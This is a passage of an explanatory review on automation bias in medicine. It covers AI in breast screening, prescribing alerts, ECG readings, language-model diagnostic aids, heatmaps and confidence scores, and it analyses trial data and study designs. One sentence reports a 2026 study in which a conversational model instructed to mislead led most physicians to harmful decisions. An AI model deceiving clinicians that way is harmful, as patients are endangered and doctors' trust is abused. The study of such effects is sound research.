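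| Study | Cases only the AI flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 12 |

The German panels recalled about four times as large a share of these AI-flagged women as the Swedish or Scottish panels did, but found only slightly more cancers per woman flagged. This suggests that recalling more of the women flagged by AI may find few additional cancers. The comparison is rough because the studies used different AI systems and thresholds, and 10 or 11 cancers is a small number.

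About 63% of the Scottish reviews took no more than 30 seconds, and reviewers recalled fewer than 1% of the women in these cases. A reviewer who knows where the AI has placed its mark can recognise a harmless finding almost at once, so a quick review isn't necessarily careless. In 54% of the cases they dismissed, reviewers said that nothing had changed notably since an earlier mammogram. Four of the 11 additional cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration, where the arbiters had decided against recall.

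In the German study, the AI missed 13 of the 115 cancers, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. At least one radiologist flagged each of the 13 without seeing the AI's output. If the radiologists had seen the AI's low scores, they might have missed some of these cancers.

### What arbitration discarded in an English experiment

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested arbitration on a much larger scale. Using mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, they compared the original pair of human readers with the original first reader paired with Google's AI. Twenty-two present-day readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. In the AI group, these readers looked at the current and earlier images first, then saw the colleague's opinion and the AI's marks at the same time.

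After arbitration, the AI group did about as well as the human group, with sensitivity of 49.2% versus 48.0% and specificity of 96.8% versus 96.5%. Sensitivity was low in both groups because the researchers also counted 371 cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later, many of which the original readers had not seen.

| | AI and one reader | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Later cancers flagged before arbitration | 124 | 51 |
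| Later cancers still recalled after arbitration | 31 | 21 |

The AI greatly increased the number of cancers that the service might have found early, but arbitration removed three-quarters of them, compared with about three-fifths in the human group.

Some of those dismissals were reasonable. The arbiters overruled the AI's recall of 93 cancers, including some that the original service had detected. The researchers knew the tumour's location in 84 of these cases. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36, so the arbiters could not have found the cancer by accepting its mark. It had marked the cancer correctly in another 44, though 20 of those images also had marks elsewhere. The remaining four cases had more than one cancer, and the AI had located one and missed another.

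Earlier mammograms may have falsely reassured the arbiters, since a cancer can look stable for years. Earlier images were available for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with about half of all the AI group's arbitrated cases. The AI did not analyse these images, so the arbiters had good reason to think they had information it lacked.

The arbiters were also usually right to be sceptical of the AI. When it recalled a woman without cancer, they overruled it in 2,307 of 3,124 cases. The remaining 817 women, about a quarter, would have had unnecessary tests. Some of these recalls may be commission errors, but in others the human first reader had probably wanted a recall too.

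Replacing one reader with the AI cut first and second readings by 46%, after allowing for women whose images the AI could not process. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

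A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that replacing one of two human readers with AI would have increased cancer detection before arbitration but missed 40 cancers that the two human readers had detected, 35 of them high-risk.

### MASAI and PRAIM

MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, tested using AI both to assign readers and to show them its output. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that women with AI scores from 1 to 9 had one reader and those with a score of 10 had two. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University. The comparison group had standard double reading without AI.

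Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an early analysis had found similar recall rates, 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it.

Screening can detect more cancers without preventing later ones, especially if the extra cancers are slow-growing. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, among 105,934 women. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, but it met the trial's standard for showing that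 AI-supported screening was no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

MASAI is the strongest evidence that a service can give most women a single reader and AI support without missing more cancers overall. In the table of arrangements, single reading with a visible AI output had the worst result for cancers the AI misses. MASAI suggests that such cancers were rare enough, or that the AI helped enough with other cancers, to prevent an overall increase in missed cancers.

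*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study that covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI used in the study. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each saw the AI's results only if they chose to use the AI-supported software for that case.

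The software combined AI-first and AI-second reading. A "normal" tag appeared from the start on mammograms that the AI classified as clearly unsuspicious. The radiologist first read the most suspicious mammograms without help. If she judged one normal, a "safety net" alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The safety net appeared in 2,233 cases, and radiologists accepted its suggestion in 1,077. The accepted suggestions led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the other radiologist might have found some of them.

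PRAIM was not randomised. Some radiologists used the AI software mainly for mammograms with the "normal" tag and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar results with several methods. The benefit is therefore plausible, but MASAI is stronger evidence of cause and effect.

### How automation bias can coexist with a good result

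A programme's overall result reflects both the errors that AI prevents and those it causes. Suppose AI leads readers to find 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women and to miss 0.2 that they would have found alone. Detection would rise by 1.4 per 1,000, as it did in MASAI. But among 53,000 women, roughly the number in one arm of that trial, about 11 would have a cancer missed because of automation bias.

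The MASAI trial could not identify women whose cancers were missed because a radiologist relied on a low AI score, since nobody read the same mammogram with and without AI. If a radiologist reads a low-scoring mammogram as normal and cancer appears a year later, the radiologist may have relied on the score or missed the tumour anyway, or the tumour may not have been visible at the time.

The comparison group does not solve this problem, because its mammograms had two readers, no risk scores and no marks. A difference in interval cancers therefore measures the combined effect of all three changes. Specificity does not isolate commission errors either, because false marks can lead a radiologist to recall some healthy women while low scores lead her to recall fewer others.

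If a trial runs the AI silently in the comparison group, as PRAIM did, researchers can take the mammograms that the AI classified as normal and compare those read with the tag visible to those read with it hidden.

| Mammograms the AI considered normal | Tag visible to at least one reader | Tag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
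| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists found fewer cancers when the tag was visible, as they would if they were making omission errors. But chance could explain much of a difference based on 45 cancers, and the radiologists' choice of software may have left fewer cancers in the group read with the tag visible. They also recalled slightly more of these women, which does not suggest that the tag generally made them less cautious. Interval cancers would provide a better test, but Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have data on them.

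Even if the tag caused some misses, they would be few compared with the 204 cancers found after safety-net alerts. A service could reasonably accept that trade-off while still trying to reduce the misses.

In ScreenTrustCAD and the GEMINI study, radiologists made their first decisions without seeing the AI's output, so these studies provide little evidence about how it would have affected those decisions. GEMINI's estimates of reduced workload come from simulations, which assume that readers would behave the same way if AI replaced some of their colleagues. But a first reader who knows that only an AI will check her work might become more or less careful.

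### The experiment nobody seems to have done

No published experiment seems to have varied a colleague's opinion and an AI output independently for the same reader. Sossavi and colleagues showed their second readers only one earlier opinion per case. Warren and colleagues showed arbiters both opinions but did not vary either one. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the two opinions always conflicted, so those cases provide no evidence about what happens when a colleague and an AI make the same mistake.

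Combining a colleague's opinion with an AI output may be the most dangerous case, because agreement between the two inspires confidence even when one adds no new information. If the colleague had already seen the AI's output, treating the two as independent would be signal dependence neglect. The error would be especially misleading here because the colleague appears to have checked the AI's output.

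A suitable experiment would give readers the same mammograms under nine conditions, in which the colleague's opinion and the AI's are each "recall", "no recall" or hidden. The researchers would assign these conditions at random to cases with a known diagnosis, so that each opinion was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The condition with both opinions hidden would show what readers decide alone, and the four with one hidden would show the influence of each source. Comparing these with the other four would show whether two wrong opinions mislead readers more than expected from their separate effects, and which source readers follow when the two conflict.

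It would also help if the researchers attributed the same opinion to the colleague in some readings and to the AI in others, as Gaube et al. did. They could also tell some readers that the colleague had decided before seeing the AI's output and others that she had decided afterwards. Readers who combine evidence well should give her agreement with the AI more weight if she decided before seeing the output.

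The number of readings required is probably one reason nobody has done this. Suppose readers detect about half of the cancers, and researchers want to know whether two wrong opinions together lower that rate by 10 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting such a difference, they would need about 780 readings of cancers in each of four conditions, or more than 3,100 in total. Twenty radiologists would each have to read over 150 cancers, along with enough normal mammograms to make the task realistic. The study would actually need more readings than this, because readings by the same person, or of the same mammogram, are not independent.

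## Automation bias in decision support outside imaging

Computers also interpret electrocardiograms, warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions and suggest diagnoses. Experiments with these systems help show which features of automation bias are general and which are specific to imaging. Outside imaging, clinicians usually have the relevant facts in writing, so they seldom make mistakes because something was too faint to see. If wrong advice still misleads them, poor visibility cannot fully explain automation bias.

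### What the most quoted figures rest on

Researchers often cite findings that clinicians change a correct answer to a wrong one after computer advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Both figures come from a systematic review of 74 studies, 26 of them from aviation, that Goddard carried out for her doctorate (*Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, 2012). Rosbach and colleagues credit the 26% to a later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, but Goddard calculated it.

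The range of 6% to 11% comes from four studies of negative consultations, in which clinicians abandon a correct answer after using decision support: Friedman (1999) found 6%, Westbrook (2005) 7%, Berner (2003) 8% and McKibbon (2006) 11%. These are percentages of all cases, including those the clinicians first got wrong, which makes the harm look small. Westbrook's clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using the computer system and 50% afterwards. They abandoned a correct answer in 7% of cases, which is about a quarter of those they first had right. But they must also have corrected a wrong answer in 28% of cases, four times as many. In Friedman's study, there were twice as many corrections as abandoned correct answers.

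Goddard calls negative consultations, in which a clinician changes a correct answer to a wrong one after consulting a system, the clearest measure of automation bias. But Goddard warns that these studies did not control for other causes. Some clinicians might have changed their answers anyway. McKibbon's physicians also chose their own electronic information sources, so some may have misread a correct source.

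The 26% comes from four studies with control groups, which Goddard pooled. Three of them, by Hillson (1995), Tsai (2003) and Southern (2009), were experiments on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity and often come with a computer's interpretation. The fourth, by Sowan (2006), asked nurses to find errors in orders for children's drug infusions. The table shows how often participants made the error being studied.

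| Study | With the wrong computer output | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

The pooled risk ratio is 1.26 (95% CI 1.11 to 1.44). Participants made about 54 wrong decisions for every 100 wrong outputs, compared with 42 per 100 when they worked without the computer, a difference of about 12. Without control groups, the researchers might have attributed all 54 to the computer. Sowan's study is a less direct test than the other three because it compared computer-generated orders with handwritten ones, not advice with no advice.

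Some of the extra errors would have had serious consequences. In Southern's experiment, 17 of the 56 residents who saw a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to reopen a blocked artery, compared with 5 of the 49 who did not see one.

Doctors also follow wrong computer readings of ECGs in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs on which the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the patient received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

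### When checking costs more than accepting

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in healthcare, and found that automation bias can occur even when people are doing a single task. Researchers who study pilots and process operators had mostly thought that it occurs only during multitasking. The single tasks were typically diagnostic and had high verification complexity, meaning that users had difficulty checking whether the computer was right. The evidence linking verification complexity to automation bias is indirect, because it comes from comparing different studies, few of which tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

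The link makes sense, because checking takes effort and usually confirms the output. A check is worth making if:

cost of checking < chance that the output is wrong × chance that the check reveals the error × cost of the error

Suppose a doctor believes that one output in 50 is wrong, and considers accepting a wrong one as bad as losing ten hours of work. A check that always reveals the error is worth up to 12 minutes of her time. If it reveals only half of the errors, it is worth up to 6 minutes. If she believes that only one output in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect check is worth at most 36 seconds. Some deference is therefore reasonable, and it should increase as a system becomes more accurate. It becomes a bias when she overestimates the system's accuracy or underestimates how much an error would harm the patient.

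Other evidence fits this account. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites research in which automation bias was most pronounced in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and when the software let users accept its output by default. Each of these conditions either makes accepting the output easier than checking it or makes a check less likely to settle the question.

Advice about images is unusually hard to check. A doctor who doubts a drug warning can look the drug up, but a radiologist who doubts a mark on a mammogram has to compare it with earlier images or look again at the image that made her unsure. A definite answer may require a biopsy.

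In both prescribing and imaging, checking that a system was right to give no warning takes more work than checking a warning. A doctor can verify a drug alert by looking up one drug, but to confirm that no alert was needed, she has to compare every drug with the patient's other drugs, allergies and conditions. Similarly, a radiologist has to search the whole image when the AI marks nothing.

### Prescribing alerts that were wrong or missing

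Automation bias persists even when the answer is easy to look up. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was clearly unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

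Each student had correct alerts for three patients, wrong alerts for three and no alerts for three. When the alerts were wrong, the software flagged a safe drug instead of the unsafe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against a drug reference built into the system.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
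|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions. But when the software failed to flag an unsafe drug, students prescribed it far more often than when they had no alerts. Without alerts, students knew that nothing was checking their work, so the difference suggests that with alerts they left some of the checking to the software. False alarms had an even larger effect, because students rarely withheld a safe drug without one.

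The experiment was a weak test of whether difficulty affects automation bias. Longer cases, with eight drugs instead of three, did not increase the bias, but they may not have been much harder, since students without alerts missed about as many unsafe drugs in the short cases as in the long ones. Interruptions had no clear effect. The participants were also inexperienced, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing. But Goddard and colleagues had already found commission errors among general practitioners, some of whom replaced a correct prescription with a wrong one after bad advice.

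Lyell and colleagues also cite laboratory studies in which some people followed a wrong output even after opening all the information they needed to reject it. The researchers describe this as looking but not seeing. The mammography readers who looked at a tumour for more than a second and still dismissed it made a similar error, so it evidently does not depend on the evidence being faint or hidden.

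### Language models

An alert or a risk score gives a conclusion, while a language model can also give reasons for it. These reasons give a doctor more to check, but they could also make checking seem unnecessary, because a fluent justification for a wrong diagnosis may contain nothing that looks wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested physicians trained in the use of AI. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*. The physicians could choose whether to consult its advice, which contained deliberate errors for one group but not for the other. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong advice misled the physicians despite their training. However, because the comparison group received correct advice, the difference between the groups combines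 the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

Doctors can also underuse a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those with conventional resources scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors in the later trial by Everett and colleagues gained more from a customised version of the model.

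A 2026 trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, is especially useful because the model made the errors itself. The AI listened to simulated consultations and suggested diagnoses while the physician was still asking questions. When its suggestion was wrong, physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden. The difference of 16 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a small decrease to an increase of about 36 points. As in the ECG experiments, many of the errors that matched the AI's would have occurred without it.

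The format of a model's answer may also affect how often physicians follow its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, physicians followed a wrong first-choice diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases when the model gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. They followed a wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases when it gave its standard answer. Physicians may assume that a model that gives a list has already considered the alternatives. However, the formats came from different prompts, so the wrong answers, and how easy they were to recognise, may also have differed.

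Talking with an AI model can make doctors more confident without making them more accurate. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, their confidence rose and the work felt easier, even in cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. Feeling surer after consulting a model is therefore little evidence that a doctor has checked its answer.

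Clinical training gives some protection against automation bias. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations swayed people with clinical training much less, but still had some effect on them. Training may offer less protection against a model that someone has instructed to mislead. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), most of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision while using such a model.

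Evidence from ordinary clinics is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that looked for signs that physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other physicians, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about automation bias, because a physician could adopt an occasional wrong suggestion without changing the overall pattern of her notes.

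### Sixty patients who contradicted the AI

In most of these experiments, clinicians never learned whether the advice had been right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians stop believing an AI when the outcomes of their own decisions contradict it. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 self-reported physicians recruited through an online survey platform.

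Each physician treated 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately found out whether the patient recovered.

The AI's labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Afterwards, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

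| | Share given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels influenced what the physicians did and what they later believed. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about ten fewer patients in the low-sensitivity group than in the other. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about five of those ten would have recovered only with treatment.

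The labels also produced evidence that seemed to support them. At the average rates of treatment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients in the first experiment would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, but only because physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" group. To recognize this, a physician had to compare just the treated patients in each group, about 70% of whom recovered in both.

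In the second experiment, patients were equally likely to recover with or without the drug. To discover this, physicians needed to see what happened to patients who did not take it. But on average, they left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 16 who took the drug and recovered. Vinas and colleagues attribute the high ratings to a known illusion, in which people believe that a treatment works because treatment and recovery are both common.

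The physicians' response to the labels may have been reasonable. They knew nothing about the disease, and the researchers did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI. Each physician also saw too few patients to rule out a modest difference between the groups. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot fully distinguish a cognitive bias from sensible deference to an expert system. Trust in the AI does less to justify the ratings in the second experiment, because the physicians knew that nobody had proved the drug effective.

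It is also unclear how much the effect depended on the labels coming from an AI. No group received the same labels from a human or saw patients without labels. The researchers had previously found the same pattern among internet users who were not told that the classification was AI-based. The results may therefore reflect anchoring on a label more than special deference to machines. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable were not significantly more influenced by its labels when deciding whom to treat.

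Breast screening similarly limits the feedback radiologists get. Further tests soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer, but a missed cancer can stay hidden for years, so radiologists who trust low AI scores will see few of the cases that could change their minds.

### How many patients a planted error represents

These experiments mainly measure how likely a clinician is to follow an output when it is wrong. The results are a poor guide to rates of harm in hospitals because, as critics often point out, researchers plant far more errors than working systems make. The prescribing software was wrong for a third of each student's patients, and the AI's labels in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues were pure noise.

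The prescribing experiment makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose doctors have 1,000 opportunities to write a dangerous prescription. At the students' rates, they would write 491 without alerts. The table shows what would happen if the software failed to flag different numbers of the 1,000.

| Dangerous prescriptions the software does not flag | Unflagged ones written | Of these, written because of reliance on the software | Flagged ones written | Total written |
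|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 389 | 144 | 42 | 431 |
| 100 | 78 | 29 | 75 | 153 |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 82 | 90 |

The chance that a doctor writes an unflagged dangerous prescription is 78% in every row, but the number of patients endangered by reliance on the software falls from 144 to 3 because the software makes fewer errors. At these rates, alerts would reduce dangerous prescriptions overall unless the software failed to flag more than about 59% of them. That calculation leaves out the safe drugs that doctors withhold because of false alarms.

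It also assumes that doctors rely equally on good and bad software. Lyell and colleagues note that people are more prone to automation bias with highly accurate systems, so the 78% could rise as the software improves. But the harm from this is limited, because even if doctors wrote all 100 unflagged prescriptions in the middle row, reliance on the software would account for 51 of them, far fewer than the 144 in the first row.

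Systems in clinical use can also make many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an independent test of hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software's area under the curve was only 0.63, not far above chance, although it was already in clinical use. Even a small risk per patient can harm many people if thousands of doctors use the same software.

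Planted errors may also differ in kind from real ones. A researcher can plant an error that most clinicians would have avoided alone, so the advice can turn many correct judgements into wrong ones. Real errors are more likely to occur in cases that clinicians also find difficult. In the trial with simulated consultations, physicians who had not seen the AI's suggestion made the same mistake 40% of the time, so at most 60% of its wrong suggestions could have caused a new error of that kind. Real errors are also harder to catch for this reason, because a physician who would have made the mistake herself has little reason to question it.

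## Explanations, confidence displays and training

Clinicians could rely on an AI system safely if they knew when it was wrong. Developers try to help by showing what influenced the output or how confident the system is, and hospitals can train clinicians to recognise its typical mistakes. These measures, like committing to a judgement before seeing the output, improve decisions only if they reduce trust in wrong output more than in right output.

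### How a heatmap is made and what it leaves out

Many imaging systems offer a saliency heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the output. Grad-CAM, a common method for making these heatmaps, works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. The last of these layers produces a set of small grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.

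Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would change if the values in each grid rose slightly, and uses the average change as that grid's weight. The heat in each square is then:

heat = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here A₁ is the strength of the first pattern in that square and w₁ is its weight. If one pattern has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and another has a strength of 2 and a weight of −0.4, the heat is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. The software stretches the grid to the image's size and colours it, usually with red for the highest values.

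The heatmap's grid often has only 7 by 7 squares, so each square covers 5 cm on a chest X-ray 35 cm wide. Such a heatmap can indicate a region but cannot outline a tumour. It also doesn't show what the AI detected there or why that counted as a sign of disease.

*PulmoX-Net*, a paper about a chest X-ray classifier, reports that clinicians checked 100 of its Grad-CAM heatmaps. In 95, the highlighted area at least partly matched the expected location of the abnormality, and nine were visibly influenced by image artefacts. But the classifier had been right about all 100 images. To tell whether heatmaps can expose errors, one would also need to know how often they look plausible when the classifier is wrong.

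Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and its heatmap looks plausible for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A plausible heatmap should raise a reader's confidence in the answer only from 90% to 91%. An implausible one should lower it to 69%, which is a useful warning, but 80% of the wrong answers would come without it.

Heatmaps can also vary for reasons unrelated to the patient. *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, a paper on distinguishing two types of heart failure, averaged the heatmaps of five models trained from different random starting points to make the result more stable. A radiologist using a single model would not have that safeguard.

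Developers may get more from heatmaps than clinicians do, because a developer can look for patterns across hundreds of images, while a clinician has to judge one heatmap at a time. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review, points out that heatmaps can reveal a model's reliance on background texture or compression artefacts before anyone uses the model on patients, whereas the area under the curve would not.

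### Whether explanations help readers reject wrong output

In the Milan experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they had heatmaps, but the heatmaps appeared only in the last round and the errors were artificial. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) found little benefit in a much larger experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

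The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with their chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes. They assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

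Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with AI.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by only 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance (95% CI −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes both a slight increase in harm and a reduction of more than half.

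The researchers tried to make the bias easy to spot. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team expected participants to notice such errors and was surprised when they did not. Participants may not have compared the highlighted area with the diagnosis, or may not have known what the comparison meant. Radiologists might have done better because they know more about what each part of an X-ray can show.

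But radiologists did not clearly benefit from explanations in an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*. Ninety-two radiologists, about two-thirds of them from Iran, assigned a BI-RADS category to each breast in 15 mammograms. They could click a button to see a suggested category, supposedly from an AI, that was wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. One group could see only this suggestion, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a bar chart of the features that had supposedly influenced the AI, such as the shape of a mass.

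Across the whole study, radiologists chose the right category for 78% of breasts when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The explanations made no significant difference to their errors. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, but looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

This is a weak test of AI-generated heatmaps. A senior radiologist drew the study's heatmaps by hand, marking the area most likely to be abnormal, so they could not reveal a fault in an AI's calculation. The study also split its participants into seven groups, including four that tested attitudes to AI, which left about 13 people per group, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

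The type of explanation can matter when the advice is right. In one study, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw a local explanation, a box around the area that had supposedly led to the diagnosis, while others saw a global explanation, a typical example of the diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray.

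| | Correct diagnosis with boxes | Correct diagnosis with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

About half of the boxes' advantage came from two X-rays, one of a fractured rib and one of a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. A fracture is small, so it helps to know where to look. When the advice was correct, physicians identified the fracture 64% of the time with a box and 46% with an example.

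Physicians spent about four seconds less on the advice when it came with a box, and agreed with it more quickly whether it was right or wrong. The boxes may therefore have encouraged them to accept advice without checking it. The small difference in accuracy after wrong advice could be due to chance. All the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either type of explanation is better than none.

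*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that explanations helped radiologists who were looking for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with an explainable AI and 79.1% with one that gave no explanation. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the benefit seems to have come from fewer false alarms. This is plausible because a radiologist who can see which spot the AI flagged can examine it and recognise it as harmless.

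Adding a saliency heatmap to an AI's prediction helped little in an experiment where 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The last increase was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, considers this experiment among the most reliable.

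### What may account for the different results

Some favourable studies do not test wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI was right, so anything that increased agreement would have improved accuracy. Other studies measure trust, but greater trust is harmful when the output is wrong. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in four of seven imaging studies.

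Readers also need to be able to check the explanation. A radiologist can recognise and reject a box around a harmless blood vessel, but a hospital doctor may not know how to interpret a heatmap that highlights bone. When the AI overlooks a tumour, a box or heatmap usually doesn't direct the reader to it. Explanations that show locations should therefore help more with commission errors than with omission errors.

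An explanation that shows the location of a finding well may still leave out the step where the AI went wrong. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread. Radiologists said in interviews that one type of explanation helped them check individual lesions but not how the AI had arrived at a stage.

These differences can explain why explanations sometimes improve accuracy without protecting readers from errors. The Milan radiologists may have done better with heatmaps because, as breast specialists, they could check the heatmaps, but weaknesses in that experiment's design may also explain the result.

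### Why a confidence score has to be calibrated

Readers can use a confidence score to judge how much weight to give an AI's output, but only if the score is calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the AI is right. For example, about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence should be right.

The table compares two hypothetical systems. Each is right in 850 of 1,000 cases and labels 800 of its answers "95% confident". A radiologist accepts those 800 answers and decides the other 200 cases alone, getting 80% of them right.

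| | Calibrated label | Overconfident label |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among the 800 labelled "95% confident" | 760 (95%) | 680 (85%) |
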